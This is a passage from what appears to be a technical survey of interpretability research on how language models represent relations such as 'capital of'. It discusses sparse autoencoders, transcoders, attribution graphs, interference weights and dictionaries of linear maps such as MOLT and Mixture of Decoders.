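Language offers a cleaner case, because two sentences can contain the same words and differ only in who does what. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, used sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied the grammar and word order so that neither cue revealed who had acted. They used a dictionary in which each direction corresponds to one word in the model's vocabulary, rather than an SAE. Pushing the activation along a direction makes its word more likely in the output.

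A linear probe on the full activation at the end of the sentence recovered the roles with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy in three models of 12 to 27 billion parameters. Using only the part of the activation in the span of the 16 best-matching dictionary directions, the probe was 57.3% to 58.7% accurate, where chance is 50%. A random subspace of the same size gave slightly higher accuracy in every model. When the dictionary's part was removed from the activation, accuracy was still at least 94.9%.

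A dictionary of words may be unusually bad at capturing roles, so an SAE could well do better. The probe also scored well below chance at the end of the sentence, even with the full activation, when it had to classify a pair of people absent from its training data. It may therefore have learned something closer to "the doctor acted" than a general role of actor. If the model represents roles in that form, the relevant latents would be combinations such as "doctor as actor", and the two-latent reply would not apply.

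In Gemma-3-27B-IT, zeroing the ten most active dictionary directions at the word for the person cut accuracy on questions about roles from 99.0% to 74.0%. Removing random directions did almost no specific damage to binding. In the other two models, Dawlah and colleagues found no comparable effect that they could attribute to binding. So a dictionary can contain directions that binding depends on, although nobody can read the roles from them.

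In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found SAE latents for a grammatical role. They studied how Pythia-70M, a very small model, continues "the men in the park" with "are" rather than "is", and found latents for plural nouns, for a plural subject of the main clause, and for producing a plural verb. Removing the plural latents from the subject made the model choose singular verbs. In one test on sentences such as "The man that the dog sees", setting one latent on a plural subject to its singular value moved a later latent, just before the verb, about 75% of the way to its own singular value.

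No latents for the singular were as effective as those for the plural. The model seems to mark only the plural and treat the absence of an active plural latent as singular.

"Plural subject" already combines a property with a role, and it belongs to a mechanism shown to change the verb. But the SAEs did not reveal how the model connects the verb to the right noun. Attention makes this connection by comparing queries with keys, the vectors whose dot products determine which positions attend to which. SAEs trained on queries and keys reconstructed them exceptionally well but were useless for tracing the connection. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that these vectors contain too little information for such large dictionaries. Similarly, the lookup model's SAE recovered the payloads, but the team found out how the model matches questions to addresses by measuring the dot products directly.

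### What carries over to stored relations

A prompt about the capital of France, like a question to the lookup model, supplies an entity and a relation, and a language model may well represent the two as a sum. If so, the imperfect scores for entities and relations are a reason for caution about stored relations too, since an SAE might have several impure latents where the language model has one part for France and one for "capital". The warning about reconstruction also applies, because it doesn't depend on where the fact comes from.

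The lookup model reaches its answer differently, because the payload is already in the context, next to its address, and attention only has to fetch it. An SAE could therefore pass every test in this section and still fail to capture the step from France to Paris. Its failure to find a joint address is also weak evidence about whether it could represent an operator such as W_r, because the lookup model has no such operator from entities to values.

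An SAE can also appear to capture a stored relation when it has only memorised the pairs. The capital of France is Paris in every document, so an SAE can store that pair without representing the relation. It can't do this for binding, because Alice may live in Paris in one prompt and in London in the next. An SAE could therefore do better on capitals than on Alice's city while capturing less of the model's mechanism.

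Diera and Scherp, in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested stored relations directly, but between words rather than between countries and cities. They applied probes, SAEs and activation patching to synonyms, antonyms and the two directions of "is a kind of" in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The models encode the relation from a specific word to its category, such as from "dog" to "animal", redundantly in several places, and it resists suppression. The plural in Pythia-70M was much easier to remove. When a relation is stored redundantly, a latent may be relevant even if switching it off changes nothing, because another copy may compensate.

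## How do transcoders and attribution graphs represent a relation such as "capital of"?

An SAE identifies the latents active at one layer, but getting from France to Paris takes at least one step from some latents to others. Attribution graphs show these steps. The nodes are the latents active on one prompt, and each edge records how much one latent contributed to another. If a model applies "capital of" while completing a prompt, the operation should appear in the nodes, the edges, or both.

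### From latents to a graph

An earlier transcoder latent s helps switch on a later latent t to the extent that s writes what t detects. Dunefsky and colleagues express this, for two latents at the same token position, as

contribution of s to t = a_s × (d_s · e_t)

where a_s is the activation of s on this prompt, d_s is its decoder direction and e_t is the encoder direction of t. The dot product d_s · e_t is called a virtual weight. It is the same for every prompt, and only a_s changes. For example, if a "Texas" latent has an activation of 3 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" latent, it contributes 1.5 towards the level at which "say Austin" fires.

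*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended this to cross-layer transcoders. Each latent detects a direction at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The virtual weight then uses the sum of what s writes to the layers before t's.

When the two latents are at different positions, the contribution has to pass through attention. An attention head decides how strongly one position attends to another, and it multiplies what it fetches by a matrix, W_OV. Ameisen and colleagues record the attention strengths on the prompt and then hold them fixed. The contribution through a single head is

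a_s × α × (e_tᵀ W_OV d_s)

where α is the recorded strength. They also hold the normalisation steps fixed. Everything between two latents is then linear, so the edges into a latent add up exactly to its input.

Transcoders miss part of what the MLPs do. Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part to the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. Their largest dictionary for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents, of which about 235 are active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group latents with similar roles by hand.

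### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known graph of this kind, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. Separately, latents for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group both feed "say Austin". The model takes a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

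An attribution graph describes the transcoders rather than the model itself, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of latents to negative values and observing the effect on the model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" almost unchanged. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

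Lindsey and colleagues then identified the latents for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Because the swap changed the intermediate entity and left the request for a capital alone, the result is good evidence that the model composes two relations here, "is in the state of" and "capital of". Swaps to places other than US states also worked, but some needed stronger interventions. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that those latents fit less naturally into the mechanism for states. If so, the model may not use exactly the same operation for states and countries.

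This example is a selected success, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But steps like the Texas one also appear in other prompts. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, wrote 100 questions of this form, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country, and built graphs for Gemma 2 2B with ordinary single-layer transcoders. A language model grouped the latents by their descriptions and found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. Patel and colleagues checked the other three by hand and found that the grouping had missed suitable latents in two, while the third graph had none. Doubling the group's activation raised the probability of the right capital and setting it to zero lowered it, including on questions that Gemma had originally got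 wrong. These tests show that Gemma uses the intermediate state, but they don't explain how it gets from the state to the capital.

### Where is the operator?

In the Dallas graph, the step from Texas to Austin is in the edges, and none of the groups is a relation operator. "Texas" represents the entity, and "say Austin" represents the answer. "Capital" and "say a capital" are relation-indicating latents, which would do the same thing if the state were California.

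A simplified example shows how edges can represent "capital of". Suppose that "say Austin" fires when its input is above 3, and that it receives 2 from "Texas" and 2 from "say a capital". It fires when both are active, because its input is then 4, and stays off when only one is. If California replaces Texas, "say Austin" receives only 2 and stays off, while "say Sacramento" receives 4. To cover all the states, the dictionary needs 50 weights from the state latents to the "say" latents for their capitals, and another 50 from "say a capital" to those same "say" latents. The weights from states to capitals form a 50-by-50 matrix with one large number in each row. This matrix is the operator, and a graph for one prompt shows only one of its entries.

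In this form, the operator is a lookup table, and each new state would need its own latent and weight. The model itself could still use a compact map, because a transcoder that had split such a map into separate entries might produce the same Dallas graph. But part of the model's mechanism may actually be a table. Ravfogel and colleagues describe one such solution for chained questions, an MLP whose width grows in proportion to the number of facts.

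An edge may also hide part of the operator. The Texas latent becomes active at an earlier position than "say Austin", so attention has to carry the information between them, and the edge's weight includes the head's matrix W_OV. If that matrix turns a vector for a state into a vector for its capital, the graph will show a strong edge from Texas to "say Austin" without showing how the head produced it. Ameisen and colleagues found such edges when an 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Some went directly from latents for Jordan to the output, passing only through attention, as expected if a head links the subject to the answer.

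The basketball graph also has two main paths. The words "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, and latents for Jordan promote basketball and suppress football. Suppressing either group greatly reduced the score for "basketball" and had much less effect on the other group. The two paths therefore seem to select "basketball" by adding their effects. The graph explains least about how the model links Jordan to basketball, which is the most important step for finding the operator. Ameisen and colleagues describe a complex set of mechanisms at the token "Jordan", and the group they labelled with his name includes latents for other celebrities and latents that also fire on unrelated concepts.

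Another prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", reverses the capital relation, going from the capital to the country. When each layer has its own transcoder, the graph contains a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. Copenhagen latents also activate a Denmark latent, and latents for the city and the country then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the chain with latents in the first layer, and the mutual reinforcement disappears from the graph. This graph is easier to read, but if the model does use that reinforcement, the graph is wrong about how the model gets from the capital to the country.

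The groups can also hide variation between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries made the latents more specific. If "say Austin" is split in the same way, each wording of a question about Texas could use different latents, and the table would need an entry for each combination of state and wording.

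Capitals are a fairly easy case because they seldom change. Other facts, such as who is president of France, also depend on the year. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) looks for transcoder latents that matter for a particular year and others that matter for recalling dated facts in general, then tests both by ablation and steering.

One could also study the edges themselves. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) places one SAE before a layer and another after it, with a transcoder in between. The SAE latents are nodes, and the transcoder latents provide edges from concepts before the layer to concepts after it. France → Paris and Japan → Tokyo would then be two edges. If the same group of transcoder latents supported these and other country-capital edges, that group would be a candidate for the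 operator. If each edge had its own latent, the transcoder would have learned a lookup table of country-capital pairs.

### Do the edges predict what the model does?

We can read the operator from the edges only if they are accurate. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one latent on another in their graphs and the effect of removing the first latent from the real model. They also made the same small changes to the model and to the version built from latents. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew over further layers. A short edge such as Texas → "say Austin" is therefore easier to trust than a long chain.

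Sharp cutoffs in the dictionary also cause problems for attribution graphs. Many SAEs use TopK, which keeps only the k highest-scoring latents active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed one latent at a time in five pairs of public TopK SAEs trained on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. The set of active latents at the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases. A standard attribution graph can't predict these changes because it assumes that the same latents stay active. When the set changed, the latents that entered or left it accounted for roughly three-quarters or more of the squared change in activations.

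Li's remedy, the margin graph, uses the same derivatives to predict every latent's new score and then picks the top k again. On one pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change scores 1. But when Li fed the predictions back into the model for a subject–verb agreement task, the margin graph predicted the change in output less accurately than the standard graph. Latents that cross the cutoff jump between zero and a sizeable value, and decoding these jumps gives a larger change than the model makes.

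So if suppressing "Texas" made a latent for Oklahoma appear, the cutoff might be the cause rather than a mechanism in the model. With a ReLU SAE, which has no jump at its cutoff, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the squared change. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders use a fixed threshold for each latent instead of a ranking, so Li's figures may not apply to the Dallas graph. However, a latent's activation also jumps when it crosses such a threshold. The Sacramento result is more reliable than any single edge because it is a change in the model's own output.

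Li also transferred graphs between SAEs trained from different random seeds. Much of a graph was lost when each SAE kept only its own active latents, and the loss was concentrated in latents just below the cutoff. So two researchers with equally good dictionaries could draw noticeably different graphs of the same model.

### Reading the whole table

A graph for one prompt shows one entry of the operator, but virtual weights don't depend on the prompt and exist for every pair of latents. In principle, one could read the whole operator from the weights that connect country latents to "say" latents. Interference makes this difficult, because the latents' directions overlap, so even unrelated latents have nonzero virtual weights. When Ameisen and colleagues looked up the largest weights of a latent that promotes the names of games, many of them led to latents with no clear connection to games.

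Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced the effect in a network that has to squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

Ideally WᵀW would be the identity matrix, connecting each feature only to itself. This is impossible with only 20 dimensions, so interference weights also connect many unrelated features. In two networks trained from different random seeds, the useful weights were consistently positive, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

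Olah and colleagues consider defining an interference weight either as the difference between the weight the network has and the one it would have if it had room for every feature, or as a weight that can be removed without making the network's loss worse. Applying either definition to a large model takes a great deal of computation. Discarding small weights takes much less, but in a more realistic toy model the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues call these results preliminary, but they think interference may be the main obstacle to understanding a model's circuits across all inputs.

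A cheaper filter uses data on which latents fire together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight V_ij from latent i to latent j by a ratio of averages:

V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

If latent i is never active when latent j is, the filtered weight is zero. This filter made the connections of the game latent much easier to interpret. However, it handles inhibition poorly, since a latent that always prevents another from firing is never active with it, so their filtered weight is zero. A large filtered weight could also reflect an association rather than a relation. Texas appears in many texts with Houston as well as with Austin, so a large weight would not by itself be evidence of "capital of".

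*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studied the problem in a real single-layer transformer. Its 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights among tokens, positions, latents and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but other parts of the model normally outweigh it.

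They measured how much each weight affects the output and, for a sample of weights, whether removing each one raises the loss. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. (A nat is a unit of information, and the model's final training loss was about 3.33.) A weight's raw size was a much worse guide to whether it could be removed. But nearly half of the sampled weights lowered the loss on average, which leaves tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model. Keeping about 2.4% of the weights would retain 90% of the total benefit, though this estimate ignores the combined effect of removing many weights at once.

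Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is unlikely to give a sparse description, but that a better choice of components might. Relations are a good example of what the current components may be missing. A table of 200 countries and 200 capitals has 40,000 possible weights. Even a perfect filter would leave 200, one for each country, and someone would still have to recognize that they belong to one operation.

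### Training for sparse connections

Instead of filtering the connections afterwards, one can train the dictionary to have few of them. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two SAEs together, one on an MLP's input x and one on its output y. They treat the path from input latents through the MLP to output latents as a single function and penalise large entries in its Jacobian J:

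‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

A full Jacobian between two dictionaries of 32,000 latents would have about a billion entries per token. With TopK SAEs, only k latents are active in each dictionary, so only the k × k entries between them can be nonzero. This keeps training time to about twice that of one ordinary SAE.

On Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, this produced far fewer large connections with only a slight loss of reconstruction quality. Automatic interpretability scores stayed about the same. The connections were also much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that the method picks up something learned in training.

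The Jacobian describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues tested whether it also holds for a larger one. They subtracted 1 from an input latent's activation (a typical value is 2.5) and found that the Jacobian predicted the size of the change in an output latent almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. The test changes one latent at a time, so it can't detect interactions between inputs. For example, if a Paris latent responded to the product of a France latent and a "capital" latent, it would be exactly linear in each while the other was held fixed.

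For capitals, this penalty might favour a lookup table over a compact map, because the map would need many more nonzero connections. A penalty on active latents also favours a lookup table. Farnik and colleagues did not test relations, and their method applies to one MLP layer at a time.

In sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders, a mask sets most virtual weights to zero during training, so each latent can receive input from only a few earlier ones. The permitted connections are the same for every prompt. A "say Paris" latent would therefore have a short, fixed list of inputs, which one could read without building a graph for each prompt. In an early trial on Pythia-70M, reconstruction improved as the number of permitted connections grew, but a large share of the latents never fired. Splitting is also a problem, because if the dictionary has a latent for each country but none for countries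 in general, a latent that should respond to any country needs about 200 connections.

Sparse connections don't guarantee accuracy either. Turner and colleagues cite a replication in which circuits from a transformer trained to have mostly zero weights were small and interpretable but sometimes unfaithful to the model's computation.

### Why the model attends to France

None of these graphs show why the model attends where it does. For the prompt "France borders Spain. The capital of France is", a graph with fixed attention could show that information about France reached the last position, but not why the model attended to "France" rather than "Spain". Ameisen and colleagues say this makes their graphs essentially useless for some prompts.

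Attention scores can nevertheless be broken down into latents. The query and the key are the activations x_q and x_k at the two positions, each multiplied by its own matrix. In their dot product, the two matrices combine into one:

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

This is bilinear. If x_q is a sum of directions u_i with activations a_i, and x_k is a sum of directions v_j with activations b_j, the score becomes

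score = Σ_{i,j} a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term belongs to a pair of latents, one at each position. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already traced how individual latents help form an attention score. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the pairs to attribution graphs and recorded which heads carried each edge. They used SAEs at every layer, because the number of possible chains of heads between two distant transcoder latents grows exponentially. In exchange, the steps through MLPs are no longer exactly linear.

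The example closest to a relation operator is the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est*, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "grand". The earlier graph had an unexplained edge from latents for "small" to latents for "large". Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of attention heads carries this edge. These heads attend to "petit" partly because "opposite" latents at the last position match adjective latents at "petit". When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" latents, the model began to produce synonyms of "petit", such as "faible".

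Here the latents that indicate the relation seem to activate the heads, while the heads' own matrices may turn "small" into "large". If so, the operator would be a map stored in the weights, and no latent would represent it. This would also explain how a function vector can trigger antonyms even though no fixed vector turns every word into its opposite. However, the experiment covers only one pair of words. We would have to apply these heads' matrices to many other adjectives to establish that they hold a general map.

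Kamath and colleagues also found a case in which the model seems to use a relation without computing its answer. Asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it answers "No". They found "concordance" attention heads, which attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance" heads, which do so when they don't. Replacing yellow with red in the input to these heads' attention was enough to flip the answer to "No". They had expected the model to work out "yellow" first and compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. The same heads also helped the model judge sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

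A model could confirm that Paris is the capital of France by matching the two names, without retrieving one from the other. It may therefore use different weights for prompts that ask for the capital and prompts that ask for confirmation, so latents found with one kind of prompt may not work for the other.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary size, so researchers have tried to group them. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns the weighted pairs into readable rules, which raise or lower the likelihood of an output latent when certain latents occur together in the input. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits W_QK into low-rank parts, each of which raises the attention score when the query and key align within a small subspace. A head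 that checks capitals could store 200 country-capital matches separately, or it could have one such subspace in which every country aligns with its own capital. Researchers could test this by estimating the subspace from half of the countries and checking whether it also matches the other half with their capitals.

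## Can the elements of a dictionary be maps instead of directions?

Each element of a dictionary can be a map, so that one active element can take France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. This is an alternative to searching a dictionary for the many connections that make up an operator. In July 2025, Lindsey and colleagues proposed such a dictionary, the sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT). Like a transcoder, it approximates an MLP layer. They describe the work as preliminary.

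Lindsey and colleagues use addition as their motivating case. Transcoders had split it into latents for single entries in an addition table, such as one that fires when the last digits are 6 and 9 and promotes an answer ending in 5. A full table of last digits has 100 entries. But if the digits lie on a circle, 36 degrees apart, as in Paccanaro and Hinton's example, then "+9" is a rotation by 324 degrees, which takes 6 (at 216 degrees) to 5 (at 180 degrees). Ten such rotations, each a rank-2 matrix, would replace the whole table. Lindsey and colleagues accept that the table is accurate in some sense, but object that it is inefficient and misses structure in the model, since other work suggests that transformers arrange numbers geometrically.

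### How MOLT works

A MOLT computes

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t·x − b_t) · U_t V_t x

The first factor is a gate. It measures how strongly the input x points along e_t, subtracts a threshold b_t, and is zero for most transforms on any one input. The second factor is the map. If the transform has rank r, V_t maps x to r numbers and U_t maps those numbers to an output vector. The direction of the output therefore depends on the input, whereas a transcoder latent's output direction is fixed.

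The sparsity penalty applies to each gate multiplied by the size of its matrix:

‖U_t V_t‖_F · φ(e_t·x − b_t)

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Without this norm in the penalty, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the gates and enlarging the matrices.

Lindsey and colleagues got their best results by mixing transforms of different ranks. For every transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32, so each rank had about the same share of the parameters. The 68 directions in Hernandez and colleagues' edits for "capital of" would fit into a single transform of rank 128.

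In the earlier example with 200 countries, a single transform implements the operator. Suppose the gate detects the request for a capital (e_t = r, b_t = 0), and U_t V_t = W, with Wr = 0. When France and the request are both present, the gate is 1 and the output is Ws_France. Without the request, the gate is 0. A transcoder needed 40 latents for this operator, with about 20 active at once. The transform also gives the right answer for Bhutan.

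A MOLT can still learn the table with 200 transforms that each fire for one country. Both solutions have one active transform, so counting active elements no longer favours the table. But if W preserves lengths in its 20 dimensions, its Frobenius norm is √20, or about 4.5, while a transform that only has to turn France into Paris needs a norm of 1. An L1 penalty would therefore still favour the table. Lindsey and colleagues also mention a tanh penalty, which levels off for large values, reducing the difference.

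Training probably disfavors the table mainly because transforms are scarce. With the mix of ranks above, a MOLT with as many parameters as a transcoder of ten million latents has only about 120,000 transforms, so using one of rank 32 or more to store a single capital would be wasteful.

### How well it matches the model

Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the same L0, the smallest MOLTs had lower reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation (32 times as many parameters and 32 times as many training steps). The transcoders also seemed to stop improving at the largest scales, though poor tuning may explain that.

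Part of this advantage comes from L0 counting a transform of rank 128 as one active element, just like a latent. Ten such transforms use 1,280 numbers computed from the input, while ten latents use ten. The comparison at equal scale matched the total number of parameters, but a MOLT uses many more of them on each token.

The Jacobians provide a different kind of evidence, because MOLTs are trained to match the MLP's output, not its derivatives. In an 18-layer model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were substantially closer to the real MLP's than the transcoders' at the same L0, and the match held up better as the dictionaries grew. The MOLTs' higher possible rank helps here too, but the result matters for relations because an operator has to predict what happens when a researcher moves France's activation towards Italy's.

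### A transform for France

Interpreting a transform requires knowing when it is active and what it does. Finding when it is active was about as easy as for a transcoder latent. Lindsey and colleagues found transforms that responded to particular tokens in early layers and to more abstract context in later layers. The high-rank transforms tended to be active more often. One fired on full stops and another on Spanish text. A label such as "Spanish text" gives little information about the map, which may combine many unrelated operations.

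For the second part, they trained SAEs on the residual stream before and after the MOLT and computed how strongly each transform connects each pair of latents:

e_jᵀ U_t V_t d_i

Here d_i is the direction that latent i writes before the layer, and e_j is the direction that latent j detects after it. A transform for "capital of" should connect France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. But the strongest pairs were hard to interpret, presumably because of interference weights, as with transcoders.

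Labelling each edge of an attribution graph with the transforms it passed through worked better. Lindsey and colleagues found some transforms with an interpretable function this way, but many edges passed through transforms that responded to words such as "is" or "Assistant". In one case, a France latent fed a Paris latent through a transform for France, which is specific to the entity rather than the relation. If that transform fires only for France, its matrix receives nearly the same input every time, so it does little more than an ordinary latent with a Paris direction could.

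A transform for a single country may still describe the model correctly. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* summarises earlier work describing enrichment as a lookup that depends largely on the subject's name and little on the preceding context. If an MLP adds Paris, the euro and French whenever it receives France, a transform for France would be justified. Alternatively, the model may have a general operator that the MOLT has split into separate transforms for each country. One could test this by applying the France transform's matrix to Japan's activation with the gate forced open. If the result is Tokyo, the matrix contains a general map and only its gate is too narrow.

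A theorem about mixtures of experts shows how such a division could arise. In a mixture of experts, a gate selects a few small networks (the experts) for each input. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, considers activations that are combinations of k directions v_i from a nearly orthogonal dictionary. On such activations, a mixture can approximate any linear map A with one single-neuron expert per direction. Up to a constant factor, expert i computes

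A v_i v_iᵀ x

If A is the "capital of" operator, one transform can write Paris when the input is France, and another can write Tokyo when the input is Japan. The mixture then fits A, a single general operator, almost perfectly, even though none of its transforms is A. A MOLT's low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that its transforms correspond to relations.

The theorem's assumptions seem roughly right for language models. Boix-Adsera trained sparse mixtures to imitate the middle MLP of Pythia-70M, Gemma 3 270M and Pythia-410M. On real activations, the mixtures beat ordinary MLPs with the same number of active neurons. For Pythia-410M, this advantage almost disappeared on random Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the activations, so it depends on other structure in the activations.

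Lindsey and colleagues propose, but have not tried, another possible use for transforms keyed to relations. They suggest writing the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct as a sum of pairs, each consisting of a latent and a transform from the layer before. Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, may be too rare in the training data to get its own latent, but a common Bhutan latent and a common "capital of" transform could together account for it.

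### Thousands of maps from one matrix

MOLT keeps its maps affordable by limiting their rank. The Mixture of Decoders (MxD), which Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, allows full-rank maps but makes them share parameters. It keeps a dense hidden layer z of the same width as the original MLP's and replaces the MLP's second matrix with a sparse mixture:

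MxD(x) = Σ_n a_n W_nᵀ z, with W_n = D diag(c_n)

The numbers a_n are sparse gates, and all experts share the matrix D. Each expert's matrix W_n is D with its columns rescaled by a vector c_n, so W_n has the same rank as D as long as c_n contains no zeros. Each expert needs only a gate direction and c_n of its own, so it adds about as many parameters as a transcoder latent. For Llama 3.2 3B, a layer with 86,000 experts has 604 million parameters, compared with 2.16 trillion if each expert had a separate full matrix.

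In four models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, replacing an MLP with an MxD damaged the model's predictions less than replacing it with a transcoder or skip transcoder at every sparsity level tested. When few elements were active, the MxD's reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than a transcoder's. Single experts detected concepts such as the topic of a news article about as well as transcoder latents.

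Oldfield and colleagues also tried low-rank experts. Accuracy fell notably as the rank fell, though it stayed well above that of transcoders. The drop is a reason to doubt that low-rank transforms can reproduce a whole layer exactly. It matters less for finding relations, because a relation such as "capital of" seems to need only a small fraction of the available directions.

The sharing has a cost for relations, which becomes clear when the output of one expert is written as

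W_nᵀ z = c_n ∗ (Dᵀ z)

where ∗ multiplies matching coordinates. Every expert starts from the same vector Dᵀz and only rescales its coordinates. If that vector contains Paris in some coordinates and the euro in others, an expert can select one of them. An MxD thus suits a model that works by selection.

Rotations are harder to represent. If the hidden units depend only on the digit, and the gates only on the operation, no choice of c_n can give both "+1" and "+3", because rescaling cannot mix coordinates as a rotation does. In a real MLP the hidden units also depend on the request, so they could compute the difference between "+1" and "+3". The MxD would then be accurate, but the operator would be in its dense, shared part. Trained MxDs do develop a shared expert that performs a common base transformation, which Oldfield and colleagues compare to the matrix in a skip transcoder.

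Amplifying an expert adds λW_nᵀz to the layer's output, a vector that differs from input to input. In principle, one such edit could push France towards Paris and Japan towards Tokyo, unlike adding a latent's fixed direction. Oldfield and colleagues tested steering only on continuations of "Let's talk about", which two language models judged for a common theme and fluency, so nobody knows whether any expert does this for capitals. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms encourage narrower and more interpretable roles than MxD's experts, but they say more work is needed to compare the two.

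### Smaller maps

No larger study of MOLT seems to have followed. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents MOLT as a recent example of a shift from extracting features to extracting transformations. Two other papers from 2026 favour maps of rank one.

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, builds such maps into the language model itself, so there is no need to train a replacement for its MLPs. For each token, a gate selects eight linear neurons from a large pool, and together they apply the matrix

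Σ_i g_i w_i^out (w_i^in)ᵀ

Several such groups work in parallel. Adding a nonlinear function to the neurons raised the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of a model with 1.2 billion parameters from 18.2 to at least 20.6.

The gates identify the map that the layer applies to a token, so one can compare maps by comparing gates. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, Schug found that the model applied similar maps to characters' names and that its map for "dog" resembled those for other animals. Interventions indicated that these maps also play a causal role in recalling facts. The same comparison could show whether questions about the capitals of France and Japan share most of their gates, in which case the model has something like a relation operator. If questions about France's capital and France's currency share most of their gates instead, the maps depend on the country.

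*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) suggests that the model's own neurons may already be good units. Across 13 public transcoders, a substantial fraction of the latents active in late layers closely matched individual neurons in both their encoder and decoder directions. The transcoders were better at reconstruction and at recovering fine-grained concepts, but an MLP pruned to a few neurons replaced the original more faithfully. Merging several neurons into one transform for "capital of" would make sense only if the same group were active for many countries.

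### Sparse codes for relation matrices

MOLT learns its maps from activations. Another approach is to start with one matrix per relation and look for parts that the matrices share. Takahashi, Tian and Inui (2018) did this in *Interpretable and Compositional Relation Learning by Joint Training with an Autoencoder*, using a knowledge base (a large collection of triples) instead of a language model. They gave each relation a 256-by-256 matrix M_r and trained it so that u_hᵀ M_r v_t is high when the triple (h, r, t) is true. At the same time, they trained an autoencoder on the matrices. It flattens each one into a vector m_r of 65,536 numbers and compresses that to 16:

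c_r = ReLU(A m_r)

The reconstruction is Bc_r. Each column of B can be reshaped back into a 256-by-256 matrix, so B is a small dictionary whose elements are maps, much as Paccanaro and Hinton proposed.

Most relations had large values in only two or three of the 16 entries, although the loss had no explicit sparsity penalty. The 12th entry was associated with currencies and the 4th with films. The relation from a film to the currency of its budget had large values in both.

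The relation from a film to its country's currency should also be a composition of two relations, film to country and country to currency. For 154 such cases, Takahashi and colleagues multiplied the matrices for the two component relations and ranked all relation matrices by their similarity to the product. The matrix for the composed relation had an average rank of 130 with the autoencoder, 150 without it, and 181 when one of the two factors was replaced with the matrix for a random relation. The average with the autoencoder varied by about 27 between runs, so the autoencoder's benefit is uncertain, and the correct matrix usually ranked far down the list even when it was used.

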